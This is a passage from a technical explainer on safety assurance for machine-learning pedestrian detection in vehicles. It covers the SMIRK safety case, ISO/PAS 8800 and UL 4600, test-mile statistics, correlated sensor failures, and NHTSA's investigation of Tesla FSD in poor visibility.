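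The two collisions counted as passes because the test required SMIRK only to start braking. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 m ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. They would have taken about a second to meet. Full braking for half that time would have removed more than 3 m/s, so the brakes must have taken effect much later than the recorded start of braking suggests. Borg and colleagues report the collision but do not explain the delay.

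### What the radar contributes

SMIRK brakes only if an object passes checks by several components. The radar detects the object and measures its distance and speed, from which the software calculates the time to collision. If that is below four seconds, the camera network checks whether the object is a person. The anomaly detector then checks whether the part of the image inside the bounding box resembles the training images. Finally, simple rules exclude impossible results, such as a pedestrian flying through the air.

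The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so SMIRK rejects an object if the reconstruction error is too large. The detector was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away. In the verification data, the detector rejected every cube and pyramid, including pyramids that the camera network had mistaken for people. But SMIRK ignores a rejected object for the rest of the encounter, so a single wrong rejection could prevent the car from braking for a person.

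Removing the radar would take away three supports of the safety case.

The first requirement for the network would no longer make sense, because it applies only when the radar reports an object less than four seconds away. The developer would need a new requirement that the camera detect every relevant person without radar locating them first.

The camera would also have to supply the distance and speed. At 70 km/h, a typical camera distance error of 10 m at the relevant range changes the estimated time to collision by half a second. SMIRK's existing results do not show that its camera could do this. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, but this is probably the sideways error, since a single camera cannot measure distance that precisely at 80 m.

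The largest loss from removing the radar would be protection against ghost braking. The radar prevents the camera network from triggering the brakes on an empty road, but without it a false positive in any image could do so. At ten images a second, the permitted rate of one false positive per 1,000 images would produce 36 false positives an hour. The developer would need a far stricter target, or software that waits for several detections and so brakes later.

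SMIRK brakes only if the radar detects something and the camera network then recognizes a pedestrian, so neither sensor can make up for the other's misses. Removing the radar would therefore not deprive the safety argument of a backup. The safety case also provides no real evidence that the radar would detect everyone. The simulator gives every person, including the boy, the same radar echo, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that more realistic echoes might have changed the results. Without the radar, the argument would no longer have to assume that it works. The argument would lose much more in a car whose radar can trigger braking by itself, because that radar could respond to pedestrians the camera misses.

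### Two earlier projects

Many of SMIRK's requirements come from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers from York and the car supplier Bosch. The study considered a self-driving car approaching pedestrian crossings in the UK by day. It derived requirements for the data, then checked whether JAAD, a public set of street videos, met them.

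JAAD did not meet many of the requirements. Its videos come from North America and Eastern Europe, so some types of British crossing are missing. They include no fog, no people with disabilities, and nobody running or carrying an umbrella. Most of the pedestrians are also much closer than the 50 m at which the car has to recognise them. A network trained on these videos had a log-average miss rate of 29 percent for people at least 50 pixels tall, and 47 percent for those between 50 and 75 pixels. The study showed that written requirements can reveal gaps in a dataset before anyone relies on it, although it did not produce a safe detector.

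According to Fraunhofer's *reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, the German project KI Absicherung brought together 28 partners to make the safety of AI in cars verifiable, using pedestrian detection as an example. A later German doctoral dissertation, Feifel (2025), proposes a method for developing camera-based pedestrian detectors together with a structured safety argument.

### What the standards ask for

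The main automotive document on this subject is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024). It extends ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, to AI in production vehicles. It sets no maximum miss rate for pedestrians. ISO says that uses of AI vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptable risk. Developers instead have to build an assurance argument for their own system.

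The document covers largely the same topics as AMLAS: deriving requirements, managing data, testing, and evaluating the argument. It goes further on what happens after the car is sold, when developers should collect data from the road, periodically re-evaluate the argument, and validate and approve the system again after retraining it. It also covers confidence in the software tools used for training. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) shows how to apply the document by deriving requirements for a module that detects whether a car is inside its ODD.

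ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered projects for a full standard, beginning with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Work on a supporting report, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. That report may help developers choose numerical targets, which ISO/PAS 8800 largely leaves to them.

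UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle, including its maintenance and its interactions with people, and an independent assessment of that case. It lists many hazards and common mistakes, each of which the developer must address or explain why it does not apply, but it does not prescribe particular sensors or a fixed set of road tests. Developers also have to define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims remain true in operation. For example, if a safety case includes the claim that the car rarely loses track of pedestrians, the developer must keep measuring how often this happens. UL 4600 does not cover an emergency-braking system like SMIRK, because a human is driving, but ISO/PAS 8800 does.

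### Objections and replies

**Training on simulated images may not transfer to the road.** In SMIRK's simulator, moving clouds are almost the only variation in the background. Other objects appear only if the team adds them, so the network never had to distinguish people from signposts, bushes or litter bins. Borg and colleagues consider this a major limitation of their data.

The results suggest that the simulated images are much easier than real ones. Between 50 and 80 m, an adult in SMIRK's images is only about 19 to 30 pixels tall, yet the network missed one person in 1,450. In real images, Gauerhof and colleagues measured a miss rate of 47 percent for people who were 50 to 75 pixels tall. The networks and measures differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

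SMIRK's safety case claims safety only inside the simulator. For a real car, AMLAS requires developers to identify the differences between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter. Borg and colleagues expect their requirements to carry over to a real car, but they expect the data and deployment stages to change considerably. They also found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in two simulators. SMIRK is therefore a useful example of how to build a safety case, but its miss rates do not indicate those of a real car.

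**The requirements for the network are partly arbitrary.** SMIRK's 93 percent target comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. The team then checked that SMIRK could achieve it, which does not establish that 93 percent is safe enough. The 50 m requirement in the crossing study comes from a miscalculation. The study gives a stopping distance of around 50 m for a car that slows from 60 km/h by 20 km/h every second. The car would stop in 25 m, since 50 m is the distance it would cover in those three seconds without slowing down. The mistake happens to be on the safe side, because it leaves 25 m for the system to react.

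Defenders of safety cases could reply that outsiders can find such mistakes only because the developers wrote down their reasoning. Developers could also derive better targets by starting from the harm they want to prevent. Suppose they accept one collision due to a missed pedestrian per 10 million encounters, and the driver fails to react in one of every 100 encounters in which the system misses someone. The system may then miss at most one person in 100,000. A 7 percent limit on misses in single images cannot show that the system meets this target, because the misses may be concentrated on the same people.

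*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for its AI components. It argues that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, in which the driver may look away. The objection is correct about this step, which is the most difficult because engineers can calculate what a target implies, but regulators and the public also have a say in how much risk is acceptable.

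The safety case must be revisited each time the network is retrained, because the new network may miss people whom the old one detected, and the old test results can't show whether it does. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* criticises AMLAS for concentrating on development and not fully addressing systems that learn or adapt in operation.

Much of a safety case remains valid after retraining, however. The hazards and requirements stay the same unless the vehicle or its ODD changes, and engineers can rerun the tests automatically. At SMIRK's median speed of 22 milliseconds per image, processing all the verification images again would take less than 80 minutes. Keeping the verification data independent is harder. Each time developers learn which images the network failed on, they can adapt the next version to those images. A carmaker that updates its software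 every few weeks therefore needs a continuing supply of new verification data and people to review the results.

Developers can convince themselves with their own safety case, because wanting to release a product gives them a reason to look for supporting evidence and to stop once they have enough. As precautions, SMIRK's team had one company test the network that another had developed, and reviewers from several organisations formally inspected the requirements and the data specification. But the testers and reviewers all belonged to the same project, and the change from a 1 percent limit to a 3 percent limit still reached the published safety case.

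Outsiders could notice the discrepancy because the safety case was published. Commercial developers are less likely to publish theirs. SMIRK's industrial partners were so concerned about liability that the project largely removed the record of who had contributed what, even though the system only runs in a simulator. If a carmaker keeps its safety case confidential, it should at least give an independent assessor full access and the authority to delay the release. The assessor should try to disprove the claims, starting with the groups of people for whom the system performs worst.

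## How much testing is enough, and whether sensors fail together

A developer who decides that a detector may miss at most one person in 100,000 encounters still has to work out how many encounters to test. Rarer failures require more testing, and for fatal crashes the amount required is far more than a test fleet can drive. One proposal is to give the car two separate sets of sensors and test each on its own, but this works only if the two sets rarely miss the same person.

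### The rule of three

Suppose a detector misses people with an unknown probability p per encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of getting through n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. An engineer who has seen no misses looks for the highest p at which such a clean result would still have a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to exp(−n·p), which gives

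p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n encounters without a miss, the engineer can claim with 95 percent confidence that the miss rate is at most 3/n. A test to support a target miss rate of p therefore needs 3/p encounters without a miss. A test of 1/p encounters is too short, because a detector that misses one person in 100,000 has a 37 percent chance of completing 100,000 encounters without a miss.

Showing that a detector misses no more than one person in 100,000 takes 300,000 encounters without a miss, or about 474,000 if it misses one person during the test. That target assumes a driver who catches 99 of every 100 misses. To have the same collision rate without a driver, the detector must miss no more than one person in 10 million, and showing that takes 30 million encounters without a miss.

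The encounters also have to be independent and resemble those the car will meet. Driving past the same crossing every dry morning produces many encounters but very little evidence about wet nights. The rule also applies separately to each group of people. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, a fleet in ordinary traffic needs 300 million encounters to collect 300,000 with wheelchair users.

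The best-known result in this field applies the rule to deaths per mile. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that they have a death rate no higher than this. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

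That figure covers all traffic deaths. If pedestrians account for 18 percent of them, as they did in 2024, the rate to beat is about 0.2 pedestrian deaths per 100 million miles, and the required distance grows to about 1.5 billion miles.

Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish between two similar rates. If the cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths, a fleet needs to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. Testing injury rates takes far fewer miles because injuries are more common than deaths. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match them. The same fleet could drive that in two months.

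Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, applied the same reasoning to camera images, using German fatality figures. They estimated that testing the perception software directly would require at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. Labelling them by hand would cost at least €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019. Automatic labelling has since made this far cheaper, but the labelling software may miss the same people as the detector.

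### What a software update does to the evidence

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system, so strictly the count starts again whenever the developer retrains the network. Suppose the hundred cars receive an update every month. Each version then drives about 1.8 million miles. Even if no one dies in those miles, the developer can claim only that the version's death rate is less than about 150 times the human rate.

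How much of the earlier test evidence remains valid depends on what changed. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that testing must start again after a change to even one line of planning code, because other road users react to what the car does, and a recording cannot show how they would have reacted to the new version. Detection is easier to recheck. The way the car drives barely changes how people look in a recording, so the developer can run the new detector on the old recordings after every major update.

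This helps only if the system has a detector that engineers can test separately. An end-to-end system that outputs only a path has no such detector.

### Ways to need fewer miles

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers must supplement test driving with other methods. Each of these replaces miles with an assumption.

Simulation is the cheapest source of miles, and Waymo reports tens of billions of them. Using those miles as evidence of safety assumes that the simulator is accurate, including in the rare cases that matter most. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator may correctly predict the accident rate of one version of the driving software and still be wrong about the next, because the new version might, once in a great many hours, make an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers in a way nobody has modelled. Similarly, if a detector misses pedestrians in a certain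 kind of coat and the simulator does not include that coat, a billion simulated miles will not reveal the problem. A failure in simulation is useful because engineers can try to reproduce it on a track, but the absence of failures is much weaker evidence.

Developers can also test difficult scenarios more often than they occur and then weight the results by their real frequency:

miss rate = w₁·p₁ + w₂·p₂ + …

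Here w is each scenario's share of encounters and p is the miss rate within it. Suppose people in dark clothing on unlit roads make up 1 percent of encounters, and the detector practically never misses anyone else. An overall target of one miss in 10 million encounters then becomes one in 100,000 within this group, so testing needs 300,000 encounters from the group instead of 30 million overall. If the group's real share is 3 percent, the true overall miss rate is three times the estimate. The larger risk is that the detector also misses people in a scenario that nobody listed.

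Near misses are more frequent than crashes, so a fleet can measure their rate sooner. Estimating a death rate to within 20 percent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If there were reliably 1,000 near misses for every death, 8.8 million miles would be enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubt that any such ratio holds for the rare, difficult cases. A car that never detected a pedestrian also does not record a near miss with them, so unless a human or another sensor notices, the data will leave out the most important near misses.

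The last method is to split the system into channels and test each one separately. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance cameras and self-driving systems, has made the most detailed case for it.

### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two development fleets. One drives on cameras alone and the other on radar and LiDAR alone. In the finished car both systems run side by side, each with its own model of the surroundings. Mobileye argues that this reduces the data needed for validation from millions of hours to tens of thousands. The argument has four premises:

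1. The car fails to respond to a person only if both channels miss that person.
2. Each channel can detect everyone it needs to without the other.
3. Tests can establish each channel's own miss rate.
4. The channels miss people independently.

If all four conditions hold, the car's miss rate is the product of the two channels' miss rates. For example, if the camera channel misses one person in 10,000 and the other channel misses one in 1,000, the car misses one in 10 million. Showing each channel's rate separately with 95 percent confidence takes 30,000 and 3,000 encounters without a miss. Having 95 percent confidence in both results together takes about 41,000 in total. Testing the whole car to one in 10 million would take 30 million.

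The first premise is a design choice. If either channel can make the car brake, their false alarms add up, so splitting the system does not reduce the testing needed for false alarms. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020), written by an Intel engineer and Mobileye vice president, treats unnecessary braking as a matter of comfort, provided that the drivers behind keep a safe distance, but many drivers do not.

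Mobileye's original design, proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, avoided this problem by having three subsystems vote by majority. A dangerous miss or a dangerous false alarm then requires two subsystems to err together. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability p per hour, the probability of a dangerous error is at most 6·c·p² per hour, because there are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error. The factor c allows for some dependence between errors and equals 1 if they are independent. With independent errors, showing a rate of one dangerous error in a billion hours would take about 230,000 error-free hours for each subsystem by the rule of three, instead of 3 billion for the whole system.

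The second premise holds only in some conditions. Test drives on radar and LiDAR alone are good evidence that this second channel works on the roads and in the weather tested. But in thick fog the channel relies mainly on radar and might miss most people standing beside parked cars, leaving the car almost entirely dependent on its cameras to detect them. A developer has to establish the channel's miss rate for each condition, because an average over mostly clear days would hide the misses in fog.

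The third premise is the strongest. Weast sets a target of one failure in 10,000 hours for each channel and expects a fleet of 100 cars to demonstrate it in a few months. This is realistic, because the rule of three requires 30,000 hours without a failure, or 300 per car. (Weast exaggerates how much driving the alternative would require, however. At 30 mph, 10 million hours is 300 million miles, not the 30 billion in the paper.) Updates are also easier to manage, because a developer who changes only the camera software has to repeat only the camera tests.

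That leaves independence.

### One shared cause in a hundred

In 100 million encounters, the camera channel misses 10,000 people. If the two channels' misses are independent, the other channel also misses 10 of those people.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the camera's misses have a cause that also blinds the other channel. Both channels miss those 100 people. Of the remaining 9,900, the second channel misses about 10 by chance. The total is 110 people, or 1.1 in a million, which is eleven times worse. In general, if a share β of the camera's misses has a shared cause, the probability that both channels miss a person is

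P(both) ≈ β·p₁ + (1 − β)·p₁·p₂

| Share of camera misses with a shared cause | People both channels miss, per 100 million | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | – |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2 times worse |
| 1% | 110 | 11 times worse |
| 10% | 1,009 | 101 times worse |

When shared causes account for most of the joint misses, improving a channel in other ways helps little. If the developer makes the second channel a hundred times better but doesn't address the shared causes, the number of people both channels miss falls only from 110 to about 100. Removing half of the shared causes instead would reduce it to 60.

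The factor of eleven is the c in Mobileye's formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim only that c is small, not that the subsystems are perfectly independent. A known c of 11 would be tolerable, since each subsystem in the three-subsystem design would need about 3.3 times as much testing (the square root of 11). But c can change for a given pair of sensors. In the example it is roughly 1 + β/p₂, so it grows as the second channel improves, and a value measured on mediocre detectors would be too low for good ones.

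Even with 1 percent shared causes, the two channels together still miss about 90 times fewer people than the camera alone. Dependence weakens the proof of safety more than it reduces safety itself, because the developer can no longer combine two modest test results to demonstrate a miss rate of one in 10 million.

### What makes both channels miss

Some shared causes are physical and others lie in the way developers build the system.

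| Shared cause | Why both channels miss the person |
|---|---|
| Heavy spray from a lorry | It hides the person from the camera and the LiDAR, and leaves water on the radar |
| A parked van | It blocks light and lasers alike, and indirect radar echoes are unreliable |
| Shared training labels | If annotators left out people in wheelchairs, both networks learn to ignore them |
| Shared tracking software | It can discard a person whom every sensor detected, as in Tempe |
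| A wrong clock or calibration | It puts correct detections in the wrong place, so the software may not match them |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue on physical grounds that sensor errors are independent. Radar works in bad weather but reacts to irrelevant metal objects, whereas cameras struggle in bad weather but are not misled by metal. Fog impairs both cameras and LiDAR, but they argue that the errors differ, because the camera misses objects while the LiDAR detects false ones where droplets reflect its light. The fog measurements contradict this claim, since LiDAR also missed real objects. They add that the car would drive slowly when a channel was impaired, which is a better argument but depends on the channel detecting its own impairment.

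Two channels can also fail together without a shared fault, because some scenes are hard for both. Suppose each channel misses one person in 10 in the hardest 1 percent of encounters and nobody in the rest. Each then misses one person in 1,000 overall. If their errors are independent within those hard encounters, both miss the same person one time in 100 there, or one in 10,000 overall. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give one in a million, which is 100 times too low. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) contrasts the usual binomial model, which assumes independent errors, with a beta-binomial model that allows for dependence.

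Rain can also impair sensing and braking at the same time by shortening the distance at which a car detects someone and lengthening the distance it needs to stop. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* warns that engineers who model rain and road friction separately may underestimate the risk.

### Measurements of shared errors

Engineers express dependence as a correlation ρ, which is 0 if two channels' errors are independent and 1 if the channels always err together. For two channels,

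P(both) = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁·(1 − p₁)·p₂·(1 − p₂))

In the example with 1 percent shared causes, ρ is 0.003. Published correlations are at least about a hundred times higher, though none comes from a comparable system.

| Detectors | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Two networks, same images, same training data | 0.71–0.74 |
| Two networks, same images, separate training data | 0.57–0.66 |
| Five networks, each viewing an object from a different angle | About 0.25 |
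| Camera and LiDAR, cars in city traffic | 0.49 |
| Camera and LiDAR, pedestrians in city traffic | 0.31 |

The first three rows come from Gottschalk and colleagues, who trained small networks to classify handwritten characters and simple photographs. Giving two networks different designs barely reduced the correlation, while separate training data reduced it most, which supports the concern about shared labels. Training networks to avoid each other's mistakes also lowered the correlation, but lowering it further this way made the individual networks much less accurate.

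For the third row, five networks each classified three-dimensional digits from a different angle, as a crude imitation of different sensors. All five were wrong on the same digit in about 3 percent of cases, compared with about 0.1 percent if their errors had been independent. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that these results do not carry over directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar, which differ from one another far more than five views of the same digit do.

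The last two rows are calculated from the miss rates that Cao and colleagues reported for each detector on the nuScenes data. The data come from real sensors and real pedestrians, but the camera detector missed 58 percent of the people and the LiDAR detector missed 51 percent. The two detectors missed the same person 1.26 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent. With miss rates this high, that ratio could not have exceeded 1.7, however closely the misses were linked. If each detector missed only one person in 1,000, the ratio could reach 1,000, so the figure of 1.26 is not evidence that the ratio would be low in a production car.

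There is very little public evidence on whether sensors fail together at the miss rates that matter. In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) found that earlier research had paid little attention to combined faults. They published software that adds 94 kinds of fault, at four levels of severity, to recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data. Developers could use it to add faults to several sensors' data at once and count the people every channel then misses. This would test known shared causes of failure, but it would not show how often those causes occur or reveal unknown ones.

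Evidence is scarce partly because collecting it takes so many encounters with pedestrians. To show that the other channel also misses at most 1 percent of the people the camera misses, a developer needs 300 camera misses, and the other channel must have caught every one. If the camera misses one person in 10,000, collecting those 300 misses takes 3 million encounters, and the result supports a joint miss rate of only about one in a million. Supporting a rate of one in 10 million takes about 30 million encounters, as many as testing the whole car directly. Gottschalk and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different calculation. Joint misses are also hard to find because neither channel records a detection, so someone has to identify them another way, such as by labelling the recordings by hand.

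Mobileye's fourth premise therefore has to rest mainly on engineering. A developer can use separate labels, tracking software and computers for each channel, and can test both channels together in spray and fog. These steps make a low joint miss rate plausible, but they do not prove a rate of one in 10 million.

### The burden on cameras alone

A camera-only car cannot use this argument. Adding more cameras or a second network helps against a broken lens or a poorly trained model, but the cameras all depend on the same light, and networks that process the same images make many of the same mistakes. The developer therefore has to show that a single channel meets the whole target. If the target is one miss in 10 million encounters, this requires 30 million encounters without a miss.

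Supporters of camera-only driving reply that a large fleet can supply the necessary miles. RAND's calculation assumed 100 test cars, whereas a carmaker may have millions of customers. At 300 hours a year and 30 mph, a million cars drive 9 billion miles annually. They would cover RAND's 275 million miles in 11 days, the 1.5 billion for pedestrian deaths in two months, and the 11 billion in about 15 months. Even if only one mile in 100 included a relevant encounter with a pedestrian, the fleet would reach 30 million encounters in four months. Each update would still restart the count, but the fleet could reach the smaller targets long before the next update.

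The reply is right that it is possible to drive enough miles, but supervised miles don't directly measure how safe the system would be without a driver. If a supervising driver catches 99 of 100 misses, the crash record makes the system look a hundred times better than it would be alone. The developer can count the driver's interventions instead, but a driver may brake when the car was about to brake anyway. Waymo argues that no amount of supervised or simulated driving replaces miles without a driver. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is sound here. Waymo's driverless total, more than 200 million miles by August 2026, is less than RAND's minimum for assessing the rate of deaths of all kinds.

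A camera-only fleet also has no other sensor to reveal the people its cameras miss. The carmaker could fit LiDAR to a few thousand of its cars purely as a check, and have people review every case where only the LiDAR detected someone. This would measure the cameras' misses directly, without waiting for crashes, although it would not count anyone both sensors missed.

Finally, customers' cars produce this evidence only after the carmaker has sold them. If a driverless fleet had ten times the human death rate, about 30 people would die in 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies before widespread use. If a small driverless fleet covered 3.9 million miles without injuring anyone, that would show that its injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers, long before it had driven enough miles to compare death rates.

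## Detecting that the camera cannot see

Even without a second sensor, a car's software can try to recognise when its cameras are likely to miss people, such as in low sun or fog, and warn the driver or limit what the car does before anyone is in danger. Engineers call this degradation detection. The US regulator, NHTSA, is investigating whether Tesla's cars do this in time.

### Why an empty result can mean two things

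Fault-detection software checks that images arrive on schedule, that the picture has not frozen and that the data are intact. A camera pointing into the sun passes all these checks because it is correctly recording the light that reaches it.

The detector's confidence scores don't reveal the problem either. The detector scores only the boxes it draws, so when it finds nobody, it returns the same empty list whether the road is empty or glare has washed out the image. Low scores may be a sign of fog, but a group of distant people on a clear day can produce them too.

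As with a LiDAR in fog, detecting no one is good evidence that nobody is there only if the detector would probably have found a person in the same conditions. The software therefore has to estimate the probability of detecting a person in those conditions.

It is difficult to tell from a camera's image alone that the camera cannot see, because it depends on whatever light reaches it. A smooth grey patch in the image may be bare road or fog, and a black patch may be an unlit road that is empty or has a pedestrian in a dark coat on it. LiDAR has an advantage because it emits its own light and normally receives echoes from the road surface. If the echoes from beyond 20 m disappear, fog may be blocking the beams, although a wet road can also reflect them away.

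Camera software can check whether it still detects expected features such as lane markings, but a white line is easier to detect than most pedestrians. Suppose the line's contrast with the road is 80 percent in clear air, a grey coat's is 20 percent, and the detector needs at least 5 percent. When visibility is 50 m, the line is detectable up to 46 m away and the coat only up to 23 m. A car doing 50 km/h on a slippery road needs 38 m to stop. A check based on lane markings would therefore wrongly indicate that the camera could detect the pedestrian in time for the car to stop.

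### Checking the image

The simplest checks are image-quality measures, such as the share of pure white pixels, the contrast between neighbouring areas and the sharpness of edges. They need little computing power, but an average over the whole image can be misleading. An adult 60 m away covers about 1,400 pixels in the images described earlier, or less than 0.1 percent of a two-megapixel picture. A small patch of glare can hide that person while barely changing the average. The software therefore has to measure quality separately in the part of the image that shows the car's path.

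A blockage classifier is a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise dirt, water drops, ice, glare or fog, and it often marks the affected part of the image. It can use motion to detect dirt on the lens, which stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves past. It may fail on conditions that are rare in its training data, such as a dust storm.

Other software looks for images that differ from the training data. This can catch a problem that nobody thought to label, but unfamiliar images are not always bad ones. SMIRK's anomaly detector, for example, rejected a clearly visible construction worker. Conversely, if the training data contain many drives into low sun, the software may treat an image as familiar even though glare hides a person.

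A second sensor provides a more direct check. If the radar keeps detecting a vehicle 60 m ahead and the camera does not, one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, but it is a reason for the car to slow down. On an empty road, however, there may be nothing to compare until the first obstacle appears. A camera-only car can similarly check whether a road sign comes into view where its map shows one. Comparing cameras with one another can reveal dirt on one lens, but not fog that affects them all.

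All these methods need a threshold for warning the driver. Suppose a camera's view is inadequate for one minute in every ten hours of driving, and the software checks once a minute. If it detects 95 percent of the bad minutes but wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones, it produces about six false alerts for every correct one. Drivers may learn to ignore the alerts. If the developer raises the threshold to prevent this, some correct alerts will come later or not at all.

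A late alert is of little use. At 105 km/h (65 mph), a driver who needs 2 seconds to react travels 58 m before braking and another 62 m while stopping on a dry road, so the alert has to come at least 4 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle.

### A death in low sun

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a supervised system that relies entirely on cameras to detect what is ahead. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD (PE24031), covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in which a car using FSD had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

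The pedestrian was a 71-year-old woman who had stopped on Interstate 17 in Arizona in November 2023. She had left her vehicle to help direct traffic around cars that had already crashed because of the glare, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. A Tesla Model Y then struck her at high speed, on 28 November according to NHTSA or 27 November according to the Arizona police. Carscoops reports that video from the Tesla shows direct sunlight obscuring the road before the crash. The police said the sun had been in the Tesla driver's eyes, according to a news report quoted in *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*.

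The driver was supposed to back up the cameras, but the same sun glare impaired both, which is a common-cause failure even though one of the two channels is human. Suppose a driver reacts to 99 of every 100 people the system misses in ordinary conditions, but to only half of those it misses in glare. The driver then fails 50 times as often when a backup is most needed. In Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, compares cameras and neural networks with human eyes and brains and says that "the same strengths and weaknesses will be present" in both.

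An alert can do little to help a driver who already knows they are dazzled. It is more useful if it comes before the glare becomes severe or if the car slows down at the same time.

### What NHTSA found

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, which it must complete before it can seek a recall (KSL, *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, including the fatal one in Arizona (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

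In the crashes that investigators reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are indirect evidence about pedestrians, but they are worrying because a person is smaller than a car and usually harder to detect.

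Tesla introduced degradation detection when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla estimates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. "Affected" could mean anything from a slightly earlier alert to no collision. NHTSA says that the available data raise concerns about both the original and updated systems.

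These crashes show that FSD's warnings in poor visibility can come late or not at all, but not how often this happens. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. It is also examining six more recent incidents. On the other hand, a collection of crashes leaves out the times when the system warned the driver soon enough to avoid one.

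### The alleged defect is the missing warning

NHTSA has narrowed its description of the alleged defect during the investigation. In November 2024, its *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described a failure to fully detect or respond appropriately to reduced visibility. Since the upgrade, NHTSA has described a failure of degradation detection to recognise a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

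Tesla could use software alone to remedy the defect NHTSA alleges, if that software detected poor visibility early enough and alerted the driver properly. Adding radar would not be enough if drivers still received no warning. NHTSA does not allege that the absence of radar is itself a defect.

The investigation also leaves out darkness, although most US pedestrian deaths happen at night. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. If NHTSA found Tesla's warnings adequate in glare, fog and dust, that would therefore be little evidence of how well Tesla's cars detect pedestrians at night.

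### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, contains 24 requests, including several for the figures an engineer would need to judge the system.

One request is for the maximum distances at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. An engineer can compare these distances with the car's stopping distance. For example, if FSD could detect a person in glare only within 40 m, the car should drive no faster than about 75 km/h on a dry road. If Tesla has no such measurements, it must describe how it expects performance to differ from performance in clear conditions and give the basis for that expectation.

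Tesla must also tell NHTSA how long the system takes to recognise that something is obscuring the view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD disengages. It must describe any braking or steering before FSD disengages. These times would show whether late warnings come from slow recognition or from a decision to wait before telling the driver. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

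The agency wants to examine two pieces of software, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks how many training and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust, where Tesla set the threshold, and how many correct and incorrect decisions the software made. Tesla also has to say whether its changes to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility made the system miss more real problems.

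In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver who is looking away could miss a silent alert, though the change might make sense if the alert appeared too often. NHTSA wants to see the studies behind the change.

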